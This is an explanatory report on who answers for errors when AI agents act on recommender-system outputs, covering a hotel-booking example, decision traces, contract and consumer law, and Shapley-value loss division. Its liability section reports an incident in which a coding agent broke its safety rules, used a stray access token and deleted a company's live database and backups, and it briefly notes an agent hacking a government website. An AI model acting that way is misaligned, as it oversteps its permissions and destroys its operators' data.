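# Who answers for an AI agent that acts on recommendations: attributing errors, decision traces, delegation confidence and human fallback

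## How a recommendation becomes an agent's action and where errors enter

An AI agent is an AI system that acts in the world on a user's behalf, for example by making purchases. It often gets its options from a recommender system, which is software that selects and ranks items such as hotels on a travel site or products in an online shop. For about two decades, companies built recommender systems for people, who looked at the list and decided for themselves. When an agent chooses instead, the user may never see the list.

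The agent and the recommender often belong to different firms, and other firms supply the prices and process the payment. If the user ends up with the wrong hotel room, any of these firms, or the user, may have contributed to the mistake. Who should answer for it depends partly on law and morality, but also on how these systems fail.

A component is any part of the chain from data to action that can fail separately: the data, the recommender, the agent, a tool the agent uses, or a step where a person approves the action. A provider is a firm that supplies a component. The deployer is the firm or person that puts the agent into use and sets its permissions, such as how much it may spend without asking.

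### From the user's words to the payment

Suppose a user asks an agent for two hotel nights under $400 in total, breakfast included. The agent must first turn this request into conditions that software can check. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, treats these conditions as a proxy for what the user wants, which the user has often only partly put into words. In Sun's example, a wish for a light laptop with long battery life becomes a search for machines under 1.2 kg, with at least 16 hours of battery life, from three preferred brands. The hotel request should become a search for two-night stays with a final price below $400 and breakfast as a requirement. The agent's provider and deployer control how well this translation works, through the model and its instructions. The user controls the wording of the request, and can correct the agent's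 interpretation only if the agent shows it or asks.

The agent then sends the conditions to one or more booking platforms. Each platform's recommender searches the platform's stock and returns a ranked set of offers. The platform runs the recommender, but much of the data comes from the hotels. According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* for hotels that join its booking protocol, the hotel's system has to update rates, taxes and fees to fit the guest's details, and Google checks the price and availability against that system before it enables the final "Book" button.

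The user, the agent and the platform have different goals at this point. In Sun's account, the user wants a good outcome, the agent pursues its proxy for that outcome, and the platform seeks sales and revenue. They also have different information. An agent that has handled a user's purchases on many sites may know that user better than any single platform does, but it lacks the platform's data on other customers. Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* that the agent must therefore rely on its model's general knowledge and on the platforms' explanations of their own items. This gives platforms an opportunity to slant those explanations, a weakness that researchers have tested in experiments on shopping agents.

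Finally, the agent compares the offers, picks one and pays. Sun argues that the agent must verify that every offer meets the user's conditions, and warns that platforms or sellers may shape their product data to pass this check. Payment involves at least one more party, the merchant of record, which is the business that counts as the seller for payment purposes. Its role matters for taxes and disputed charges.

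Companies divide these components in several ways. In August 2026 Google introduced hotel booking for users in the United States in AI Mode, its conversational search. Byers (2026) reports in *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* that the user describes a trip, receives a list of options, chooses a hotel, reviews the details and pays through Google Pay. The hotel or booking platform is the merchant of record and handles customer service. Google tells hotels that joining the protocol does not affect their ranking. But according to PPC Land's *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout* (2026), Google gave no criteria in its announcement for the order of the list and did not say whether sponsored placements could appear beside it. In November Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Hotel Search Listings With Continue On Google To Book* that Google also seemed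 to be adding the booking button to its ordinary hotel search.

Other arrangements divide these steps between companies differently. Radisson and Motel 6 launched apps inside ChatGPT in July 2026, but both send travelers to the hotel company's own website to complete the reservation (Constantin, 2026, *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment*). Booking.com has its own booking agent, which Dent (2026) covered in September in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, so the firm that ranks the hotels can also run the agent that chooses among them.

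A trial that four companies announced in November 2026 came closer to full delegation (FinWave Japan, *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了*, 2026). An agent from Booked AI retrieved live airline offers through Travelport, a travel distribution firm. The user approved a specific booking and price, and the agent paid with a Mastercard credential without receiving the card number. Mastercard's system tied the payment to the approval, so a transaction that did not match it could not go through. The airline remained the merchant. The trial was a demonstration, and the companies have given no date for a commercial service.

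### Three errors in one booking

Now suppose the recommender's data leave out a mandatory $30 nightly fee at the platform's partner hotels. The agent selects one of these hotels, listed at $380 for two nights. The total at checkout is $440, but the agent pays without checking it. The agent has also treated breakfast as optional and booked a room without it, so the user spends another $30 on breakfast at the hotel. If an equally good hotel would have met the whole request for $380, the user has lost $60 in fees and $30 on breakfast, or $90 altogether.

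The missing fee is a case of biased data because it consistently makes partner hotels look cheaper than they are, while other hotels' prices are correct. A recommender that ranks by price will place partner hotels too high even if its ranking method works perfectly. The platform may have intended this, or someone may have failed to connect a data field, but the listed price would be the same in either case.

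The agent paid without checking the total, which is a model limit. It had the right condition, a total below $400, and the checkout page showed a total that did not meet it. A more capable or more careful agent would have compared the two. The $60 loss required both this failure and the gap in the data, so correcting either one would have prevented it.

In the breakfast mistake, the agent misread the user's intent and recorded a requirement as a preference. Every later step, including the recommender and the payment system, could work as designed and still produce the wrong booking. Sun makes the same point about vaguer instructions. An agent asked for "a reliable laptop for work" may buy the cheapest machine with decent reviews and ignore what the user cares about but did not mention. The hotel user did mention breakfast, so the agent's error is easier to establish than in many real cases.

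A payment check like the one in the Mastercard trial would stop a $440 charge if the user had approved $380, because the amounts would not match. It would not catch the missing breakfast, so the user would have to notice that when approving the booking.

### A research agenda for delegated decisions

The three kinds of error come from Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are We Recommending To?*, a position paper by Spotify researchers for RecSys, the main academic conference on recommender systems. *Who Are We Recommending To?* starts from what it calls an implicit contract in the field, under which the recommender optimizes and the user evaluates. A person can ignore a bad recommendation, but if an agent receives it instead, that safeguard depends on the agent.

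Abdollahpouri and colleagues name trust and accountability as one of six research directions. They write that errors in an agent's actions may arise from biased data, model limitations, or a mismatch between what the user intended and how the agent interpreted it. They offer these as examples, and manipulation by sellers could be another. They discuss it as a separate risk, but a seller who inflates product data could cause the same bad purchase as an accidental gap in the data.

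They then call for three mechanisms. The first is an estimate of delegation confidence, which they define as the likelihood that an agent's action satisfies the user's preferences and constraints. In the hotel case, this would be the probability, before payment, that the chosen room costs less than $400 and includes breakfast. The second is auditable decision traces, which record the recommendations the agent received, its intermediate reasoning steps and the actions it took. The third is fallback strategies that bring a person back into the decision when confidence is low or uncertainty is high.

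A human fallback triggered by low confidence works only if the agent's confidence is low when it is wrong. An agent that has mistakenly recorded breakfast as optional may be very confident about a hotel room without it, because the room satisfies the request as the agent understands it. A decision trace could help someone find that mistake afterward if it keeps the user's original words next to the agent's interpretation.

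Abdollahpouri and colleagues expect people to delegate only some kinds of decisions, and they place decisions on a delegation spectrum according to three factors. Preference specifiability is how fully a user can state what they want in advance, rather than discovering it while looking at options. Outcome verifiability is how well a machine can check the result against objective criteria such as price or delivery time. Stakes cover how large the consequences are and how easily someone can reverse them. On their account, an agent is best suited to decisions in which the user can specify their preferences, a machine can check the result and the stakes are low. Where one of these conditions is weaker, the agent should do less and the person more.

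| Decision | Preference specifiability | Outcome verifiability | Stakes | Suggested delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | High | High | Low | Full |
| Book a nonstop round trip under $500 | High | High | Low | High |
| Pick a family health-insurance plan | Medium | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Prepare a morning briefing on AI policy | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
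| Find a sister's birthday gift | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Plan a honeymoon in Japan | Low | Low | High | Minimal |

The ratings are illustrations, and not all of them fit the rule. The health-insurance plan and the morning briefing have the same ratings for specifiability and verifiability, but the insurance plan gets more delegation despite its higher stakes. The paper has no formula for deciding such cases.

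The hotel request would be close to the $500 flight on the spectrum. Its price limit and breakfast condition are explicit, software can check both, and the possible loss is modest. By those criteria the task is suitable for an agent, yet the booking still fails in three ways. A high verifiability rating means that an agent could check the outcome, but whether it does depends on how its provider and deployer have built it.

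*Who Are We Recommending To?* is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Abdollahpouri and colleagues do not measure how often each kind of error occurs or test a confidence estimate, a trace or a fallback. They ask how to characterize responsibility and accountability across components, but leave the answer to later work.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility, liability and accountability for a single booking can fall to different parties, though people often use the three words interchangeably. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of its AI principles, distinguishes them. Responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome. Liability generally refers to adverse legal implications of what someone did or failed to do. Accountability involves an expectation that organizations and individuals can explain the reasons for their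 decisions and actions.

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, add that accountability requires one party to justify its conduct to a forum, their term for an audience with some power. The forum asks questions and passes judgment, and consequences may follow. A firm that investigates its own agent's mistakes and answers to nobody else is not accountable in this sense.

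Responsibility means being the party an outcome is properly attributed to, because of what that party caused or its role. Accountability means being obliged to explain the outcome to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or repair it.

Suppose the hotel reported its nightly fee correctly and the platform dropped it. The platform is causally responsible for the missing data. The firm that deployed the agent may still be accountable for the booking, since the user entrusted the task to its agent and can reasonably demand an explanation. The hotel could be liable if it is the merchant of record and the law or its own terms entitle the guest to a refund. Novelli and colleagues note that a party can be accountable without being morally responsible, for example under strict liability, which does not require fault.

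Regulation can make still more parties answerable. Since May 2025, the *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has prohibited tactics that obscure the total price of short-term lodging. According to the FTC's staff guide, the rule covers any business that offers, displays or advertises such lodging, including third-party platforms. Both the hotel and the platform could have to answer to the FTC for a misleading price, but the guest might still not get the $60 back.

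The user may have nobody obvious to turn to about the missing breakfast. Under Google's protocol, the hotel's terms cover the reservation as if the guest had booked on the hotel's own site. If an autonomous agent booked on similar terms, a hotel that sold and provided a room without breakfast would have kept its side of the contract. The user would be complaining to a business that had no part in the misreading.

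### Three views of who should answer

One view is that whoever puts an agent to work, whether the user or a firm, should answer for what it does. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority applies this view to businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), which makes a firm responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A second view is that responsibility should follow cause, so that each party answers for its own component. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this view some support by attaching separate duties to prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A third view is that blame in such a chain tends to reach no one, or to land on a person who had little control over the result. This danger is related to the problem of "many hands" that Novelli and colleagues discuss.

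These views differ in their values and in their factual assumptions. Dividing responsibility by cause requires that investigators can distinguish biased data, model limits and misread intent, and can identify from the logs which step caused the failure. Holding the user or the deployer responsible for everything does not require this, but it is easier to defend if that party had a real chance to prevent the error. That chance depends on whether the agent can estimate how likely it is to be right and whether people catch mistakes when it hands the decision back. The less reliable these diagnoses, logs, estimates and human checks are in practice, the stronger the case that the wrong party will be blamed.

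## The case for holding the user or the deploying firm responsible

An AI agent has no money of its own to compensate anyone for a bad booking. A court cannot usefully punish it, and it cannot appear before the kind of forum that accountability requires. According to this view, the person or firm that gave the agent its task, access to a payment card and a spending limit should answer for whatever the agent then does.

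This rule has practical advantages over any rule that depends on the cause of the error. A guest or merchant who loses money only needs to know who put the agent to work, and the booking or the account usually shows that. Nobody has to establish whether the error came from the data, the model or a misreading of the request, which could easily cost more than the $90 at stake in the hotel example. Merchants can also rely on the bookings they receive. And a party that pays for its agent's mistakes has a reason to restrict the agent, for instance by requiring approval before payment.

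*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident that shows why restrictions matter. In April 2026 a coding agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran into a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. The deletion took about nine seconds and also erased the backups.

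PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them. But the token allowed it to delete live data, and the cloud platform did not require confirmation. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach without understanding why the model misbehaved, so making PocketOS answer for the loss encourages a precaution that works. The cloud platform could also have prevented the deletion by adding a confirmation step, but a rule that holds only the deploying firm responsible gives the platform no reason to add one.

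### Electronic contract law

US contract law has treated software as its user's tool since at least 1999, when state law commissioners completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's guide to purchases by agents. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The Massachusetts Legislature enacted this rule as *Section 14*. If a user's agent accepts an offer from a hotel's booking system, the user can't escape the contract merely because no human looked at it.

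In their official comments, UETA's drafters describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who employs it. They write that, as a general rule, whoever employs a tool is responsible for the results because the tool has no volition of its own. They assumed that the software would stay within its preset programming, but they foresaw that software might one day act autonomously and expected courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

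UETA provides little guidance on who should bear the loss from a bad contract. Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to other law. It also does not specify whose tool the agent is when a consumer types the request, one company runs the agent, and another supplies the model.

Section 10 covers errors, but its protection for individuals is narrow. Someone who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent can undo the transaction if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. They must notify the other party promptly, return what they received, and not have used or benefited from it. The parties cannot waive this right by contract. The rule would help a person who types 1,000 instead of 100 into an order form that has no confirmation screen.

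This right would probably not help the hotel user, because it covers errors that the individual makes, and here the agent left out breakfast. The drafters' comments classify a mistake by the software as a system error and mostly leave it to the general law of mistake. Relief under that law is easier to get when the other side had reason to know of the mistake, but a hotel that receives an ordinary booking without breakfast has no reason to suspect one. A guest who discovers the problem after the first night has also already used the room. Hotel sites also usually display a summary before payment. The drafters assumed a person would read it, and it is unclear whether the summary counts as an opportunity to correct the error when only an agent loads the page.

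Another part of section 10 may be more useful for agents. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. For example, a user and a platform could agree that both will compare the final charge with the amount the user approved. If the platform skipped the comparison, the user would have a good argument for undoing a $440 charge. But section 10 deals with errors in what the parties send each other, so it would not help if the agent misread the user's request before contacting the platform.

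Treating the agent as a tool also leaves the user with one fewer party to sue. A human travel agent who ignored a client's $400 limit would normally owe the client for the loss. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, a computer program is an instrument of the person using it and cannot be a legal agent. A user whose software ignores the limit can therefore claim only against a company behind the software, and needs some other legal ground to do it.

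### Rulings and statements against blaming the software

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death and read in the chatbot's reply that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after traveling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it likened to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

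Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its website. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. It reached its decision even though Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the simple rule worked without a technical inquiry, at least in this case.

The decision does not bind other courts, and the facts differ from the hotel example. The chatbot gave information, and Moffatt made the purchase. The airline was both the seller and the firm that put the chatbot on its site, so the tribunal did not have to choose among a platform, an agent's deployer and a hotel. The case supports holding a firm responsible to its customers, but not holding customers responsible for agents they use.

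California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, removes a defense similar to Air Canada's. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defenses, such as disputing causation, arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, or presenting evidence that someone else was at fault. In the hotel example, the firm running the agent could not blame the agent's autonomy for the $440 charge, but it could still blame the platform for the missing fee. AB 316 does not determine how defendants should share the blame among themselves.

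Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, applied the tool argument to AI companies at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026. Asked about an OpenAI agent that had hacked a government website in Australia, he said he would keep resisting the idea that agents "break loose" or have wills of their own, as Bolt (2026) reports in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*. "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct," he said. He also said that audit trails in many such incidents showed that people had instructed the agents to do what they did.

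These were conference remarks with no legal force. Hennis (2026) notes in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that Reuters took them to be about developers, but argues that the same logic applies to any firm whose staff instruct an agent. Ferguson's record points to a limit on his position. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, a writing service that could produce fake consumer reviews. As Brinsa summarizes the dissent, Ferguson thought a provider should be liable for a customer's unlawful use only if the provider knew or had reason to know about it. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025.

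The hammer comparison works best when an agent does something harmful that a person told it to do. In the hotel example, the user asked for a total below $400 with breakfast, but the agent booked something else. The PocketOS agent also acted against its instructions. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority compares agents to employees in its guidance, and that comparison supports the view better in these cases. An employer generally has to answer to customers for mistakes employees make at work, even when they go against instructions. That argument applies to businesses, though, and is hard to extend to a consumer who uses someone else's agent to book a room.

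Laws that require intent are also difficult to apply to agents. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, who agreed that agents do not act independently of their creators but warned that hacking laws may not reach those creators. Under the main US hacking statute, a person must have accessed a computer intentionally to be liable. The White House nevertheless prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Members of Congress, meanwhile, are drafting bills. The intent requirement matters less for a hotel booking, because a breach of contract claim does not usually require proof of intent.

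Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, falsely linked a publishing house to "subscription traps" and to demands for money that customers had already paid. On May 28, 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held Google directly liable. It treated the summaries as Google's own content, so the company could not use the legal protections that search engines have for other people's content. The court also dismissed Google's argument that users can verify the summaries themselves, which the company repeated after the ruling, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

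Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the Munich court's theory of liability unusual, though the falsehood itself is ordinary. The theory could matter for recommender systems. If a platform's AI writes that a hotel has "no extra fees," the court's reasoning suggests that the platform is making the claim itself. A price that the platform only passes on from the hotel is closer to an ordinary search result.

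The ruling is an interim injunction, and LG München I rejected part of what the plaintiffs asked for. The injunction stops Google from repeating the false statements but does not compensate anyone who relied on them. The plaintiffs were also outsiders who had no control over the summary and no chance to check it before others read it. A user who has agreed to review an agent's bookings is in a weaker position, so the court's reasons for rejecting Google's argument may not apply to that user.

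### Why the case is stronger against firms

Consumers and firms can both delegate to an agent, but they differ in what they can do about errors. Brinsa divides control over an agent into three layers. The developer decides how the agent interprets ambiguous requests and whether it asks for confirmation. The deployer supplies credentials and sets transaction limits, and the user makes the immediate request. A travel company that runs a booking agent controls the deployer's layer and often part of the developer's. A consumer who uses the company's agent may control only the wording of the request.

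This weakens the argument from incentives when the consumer bears the loss. The hotel user set a $400 limit, and the agent exceeded it. Making the user pay would at best encourage them to check every booking or stop using the agent. The firm could protect all its customers by adding one rule that blocks any payment above the user's limit.

Firms can also spot patterns of errors that individual consumers can't. A firm that receives 50 complaints about missing resort fees can investigate the platform they came from, whereas each of the 50 guests knows only about their own bill. Firms can also spread the cost of errors across their customers. Suppose a travel company books 100,000 rooms a year and pays $90 in compensation on 1% of them. The total is $90,000, or 90 cents per booking, which the company can add to its prices.

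Hennis gives an example in which the deploying firm clearly shares responsibility. A sales team gives an agent permission to edit its customer database and asks it to merge duplicate records. The agent merges the records of two different customers, and one customer's history disappears. The developer may have supplied faulty matching logic, but the team granted access without a review step and never tested the instruction.

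Some consumers have this much control too. A person who installs an agent on their own computer, writes its instructions and gives it an unrestricted credit card has made most of the choices that a deploying firm would make. If that agent mistakenly places orders with small merchants, there is a good argument that its owner should pay rather than the merchants. Most consumers don't use agents this way, and many cannot tell whether an agent or a platform is working against them. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy that would treat a company as deceiving consumers if it secretly distorted an AI product's outputs for profit or other reasons, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. The policy would let the FTC act against the company but would not give the consumer a refund.

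### Who pays the $90

The answer for the hotel booking depends on who deployed the agent. If a travel company runs it and sells a booking service to the user, then under this view the company owes the user the full $90 ($60 in fees and $30 for breakfast). The user also has a reasonable contract claim if the company accepted a request for a room under $400 with breakfast and then booked something else.

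The company can then try to recover the $60 from the platform that omitted the fee. Its chances depend on whether the platform promised accurate prices in their contract. The platform would reply that the checkout page showed the correct total of $440 and that the company's agent paid anyway. They might split the $60. Unless the model's provider had agreed to cover misread requests, the company would probably have to absorb the $30 for breakfast, because the platform and the hotel did nothing wrong there.

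If the user instead books through a general-purpose assistant, with their own account and card, the user is the delegating party and the contract with the hotel is probably binding. The user pays $440 and another $30 for breakfast. The FTC's rule on hotel fees does not give guests a right to sue. State consumer law might, but few people would go to court over $60, particularly when the full price appeared before payment. The user would have to claim the breakfast money from the assistant's provider, whose terms are likely to make that difficult. The user would probably lose the whole $90.

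### Recovering the loss

The main objection is that the delegating party often could not have seen the fault. The hotel user had no access to the platform's data and did not know that the agent had recorded breakfast as optional. Supporters can reply that the rule only decides who pays first. Whoever pays can recover the money through contracts, insurance or a card dispute, and can leave any technical inquiry to companies able to carry it out.

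Contracts work well for large firms. A travel company can require a platform to guarantee its prices, keep records and pay for errors in its data. Consumers, however, have to accept standard terms. In the US terms of use it published in December 2024, OpenAI told users to evaluate the accuracy of output before relying on it and did not guarantee that its services would be accurate. It limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. The $90 is below that limit, but the user would still have to establish a claim. Product liability law is another possible route, though the EU's new rules, for example, cover injury, property damage and lost personal data rather than overcharges.

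The platform's terms can also work against the user. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has prohibited "buy-for-me agents" and other automated systems that place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. A buyer who uses such an agent without permission is breaking the agreement and is in a poor position to complain about the result. Under Google's hotel protocol, where the hotel's own terms apply, the guest would probably have no claim against the hotel for an agent's misreading.

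Insurance also suits firms better than consumers. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering companies insurance against losses from AI tools that perform badly, with underwriters at Lloyd's of London backing the policies. Other insurers have been more cautious, and since January 2026 US insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms, to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A travel company might insure itself against thousands of faulty bookings, but an ordinary policy is unlikely to pay a single guest $90, because most deductibles are larger than that.

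Card disputes are the remedy consumers know best. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, but a charge is not unauthorized if the person who used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. The user gave the agent the card to book a hotel, and the bank may well conclude that this gave the agent authority, even though it exceeded the $400 limit. The rules for debit cards are stricter for the consumer. Under the official commentary on those rules, a consumer who gives someone access to an account is fully liable for that person's transfers, even those beyond what the consumer authorized, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Regulators wrote both sets of rules with human users in mind, and it is uncertain how they apply to software.

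The user could instead argue that something was wrong with the purchase. Federal law allows credit card holders to dispute charges for goods or services that the seller did not deliver as agreed, and Visa's dispute categories include incorrect amounts and services that do not match their description. But the hotel provided the room that the agent booked and charged the $440 shown at checkout. A record that the user approved only $380, such as the signed authorizations used in some payment systems, would strengthen a dispute over the extra $60 but not one over the breakfast.

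A successful dispute could also make the wrong party pay. When a bank reverses a card payment, it normally takes the money back from the merchant, here the hotel. If the hotel reported its fee correctly and the platform left it out, the guest would recover $60 from a business that made no mistake, and the hotel would have to seek the money from the platform.

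## The case for dividing responsibility by cause

If a bank takes $60 back from a hotel because a booking platform left out a fee, the platform loses nothing and has no financial reason to repair its data, so the next guest may well have the same problem. Supporters of dividing responsibility by cause would make each company pay for errors in the component it supplies. Their main argument is that whoever can prevent an error most cheaply should bear its cost, and that is often the supplier of the faulty component.

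### The cheapest way to prevent an error

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this argument about accidents in general in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Accidents and precautions both cost money, and a good liability rule keeps the total low by putting the loss on the party that can avoid it most cheaply.

Suppose 20 firms run booking agents that use the same platform, and the missing fee costs their customers $60,000 a year, or $3,000 per firm. The platform could repair its data for $2,000. Alternatively, each firm could spend $1,000 to program its agent to compare the final charge with the user's limit. If only the firms answer for the loss, each will spend $1,000 to avoid paying out $3,000. Together they will spend $20,000 on a problem that the platform could fix for $2,000. The firms could offer the platform money for the repair, but the repair is worth at most $1,000 to each firm,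 so at least two would have to share the cost, and each would rather let the others pay.

The result depends on which errors one counts. A comparison at checkout also catches hidden fees on every other platform, so it might be worth $20,000 after all. Only the company behind the agent can prevent the missing breakfast, because neither the platform nor the hotel can know that a user wanted breakfast if the agent doesn't pass that on.

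*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic paper on agents that use people's accounts on online platforms, similarly proposes that responsibility fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk, although its model does not single out one liability rule. In its suggested allocation, an agent's provider answers for actions beyond what the user authorized, which would include the $440 charge. The account holder answers for, among other things, fraudulent instructions and knowingly overriding required warnings. The platform answers for faults such as unfairly excluding certified agents and neglecting basic security. Inaccurate prices are not listed, so the hotel platform would answer for the missing fee only under the general principle.

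Insurance is another traditional reason for making suppliers pay. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), a California case about an exploding bottle, Justice Roger Traynor argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, extends this reasoning to most companies that train or deploy AI. The reasoning is a good argument for charging a company rather than a consumer, but it does not help to choose between a travel company and a platform, because one can buy insurance as easily as the other.

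### Separate duties for prediction, recommendation, decision and execution

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* divides the work of an automated system into four stages and assigns a different duty to each. Whoever makes a prediction answers for its accuracy and fairness. Whoever makes a recommendation answers for its grounds, such as the data and instructions behind it. Whoever makes the decision must exercise real judgment before accepting the recommendation, and whoever carries out the action must have authority for it and, if possible, a way to undo it. The hotel booking fits this scheme fairly well.

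| Stage | Step in the hotel booking | Who would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The platform estimates that the hotel meets the request for $380 | Platform |
| Recommendation | The platform ranks the hotel on an incomplete price | Platform |
| Decision | The agent accepts the offer and treats breakfast as optional | Agent's deployer |
| Execution | The agent pays $440 despite a $400 limit | Agent's deployer |

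The book's example is a loan-servicing agent that guesses customers' sex from their names. In a synthetic log, the agent proposed freezing an account or taking other adverse action more often when it guessed that the customer was a woman. Among customers of equal risk, the gap averaged 6 percentage points. The wrong arose in the grounds for the recommendation, so the book's approach would apply the remedy there, even though an employee later approved the proposals.

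Sometimes a party accepts a recommendation with so little thought that the recommending and deciding stages merge. The EU's highest court considered such a case in *SCHUFA* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information while its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. One reason was that the lender generally can't explain how the agency calculated the score.

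*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws the broader ethical conclusion from the ruling that if someone adopts a recommendation without judgment, whoever answers for the recommendation also answers for the decision. The book adds that if one agent recommends, decides and executes, the organization that delegated the task answers for all three stages. Dividing responsibility by stage therefore splits it between companies only where the work passes from one company to another.

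The agent in the hotel example accepted the platform's price without checking the total, so by this reasoning the platform would share responsibility for the decision. Taken too far, the rule would reward careless deployers, because the platform would answer for more when their agents checked less. It makes more sense to hold the platform answerable in addition to the deployer, which keeps its own duty to check. *SCHUFA* itself would not determine who pays for the error, because it concerns data protection rights. The provision also applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which include refusing a loan but almost certainly not booking an overpriced hotel room.

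### Three ways to divide $90

To divide the bill by cause, someone has to assign a dollar amount to each fault. In the hotel booking, the platform's data omitted a fee, the agent failed to check the total, and the agent misread the breakfast requirement. The $60 overcharge happens only if the fee is missing and the agent also fails to check the total. The misreading costs $30 regardless of the other two faults.

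Under the but-for test, an investigator removes one fault, keeps everything else the same, and sees how much of the loss disappears. With complete data, the agent would have chosen a hotel that really cost $380, and the loss would have been $30 instead of $90, so the missing fee accounts for $60. The missing check also accounts for $60, because an agent that had noticed the $440 total would have booked elsewhere. The misreading accounts for $30. These amounts add up to $150, $60 more than the user lost.

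The test counts the overcharge twice because either repair would have prevented all of it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same problem in software that traces agents' failures. If a failure requires two bad steps and a developer tests each one without fixing the other, each step appears fully responsible.

In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced a method that avoids double counting. Applied to the booking, it starts with a faultless transaction and adds the faults one at a time, noting how much each increases the loss. That increase can depend on the order in which the faults are added, so the method averages it over all possible orders.

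| Order in which the faults are added | Missing fee | Missing check | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee, check, misreading | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| Fee, misreading, check | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| Check, fee, misreading | $60 | $0 | $30 |
| Check, misreading, fee | $60 | $0 | $30 |
| Misreading, fee, check | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| Misreading, check, fee | $60 | $0 | $30 |
| **Average** | **$30** | **$30** | **$30** |

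Whichever of the first two faults comes later completes the pair and receives the whole $60. Each comes later in three of the six orders, so each averages $30. In general, if v(S) is the loss when only the faults in a set S are present, and there are n faults in all, the Shapley value of fault i is the sum, over every set S that leaves out i, of

|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i added) − v(S)].

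Here |S| is the number of faults in the set, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those faults come before i. The values always add up to the total loss. The platform would pay $30 and the company behind the agent $60.

*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) applies this method to simulated payment systems. In one case, a merchant lost $28 on a $24.99 order after the network dropped one message and delivered another out of order. Repairing either fault would have prevented the loss, so the Shapley value assigns $14 to each and nothing to five other faults also present. Such interactions were common in the simulation. In 27.8% of the episodes where message faults affected the loss, repairing messages one at a time did not account for the full effect. That figure depends on how Sharma generated the faults, and the agents were simple deterministic programs rather than language models,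 so the rate for real booking agents could be very different.

The but-for test can also attribute too little of a loss. Suppose the agent recorded breakfast as optional and the platform wrongly labeled the room "breakfast included." If the agent had understood the request, it would still have trusted the label and booked the room. If the label had been correct, the agent would still have booked a room without breakfast, because it thought breakfast was optional. Fixing either error alone changes nothing, so the test assigns $0 of the user's $30 loss to each. The Shapley value of each error is $15. Sharma found that in only 5.6% of the episodes with this kind of loss, every repair of one error alone scored zero even though the total effect did not.

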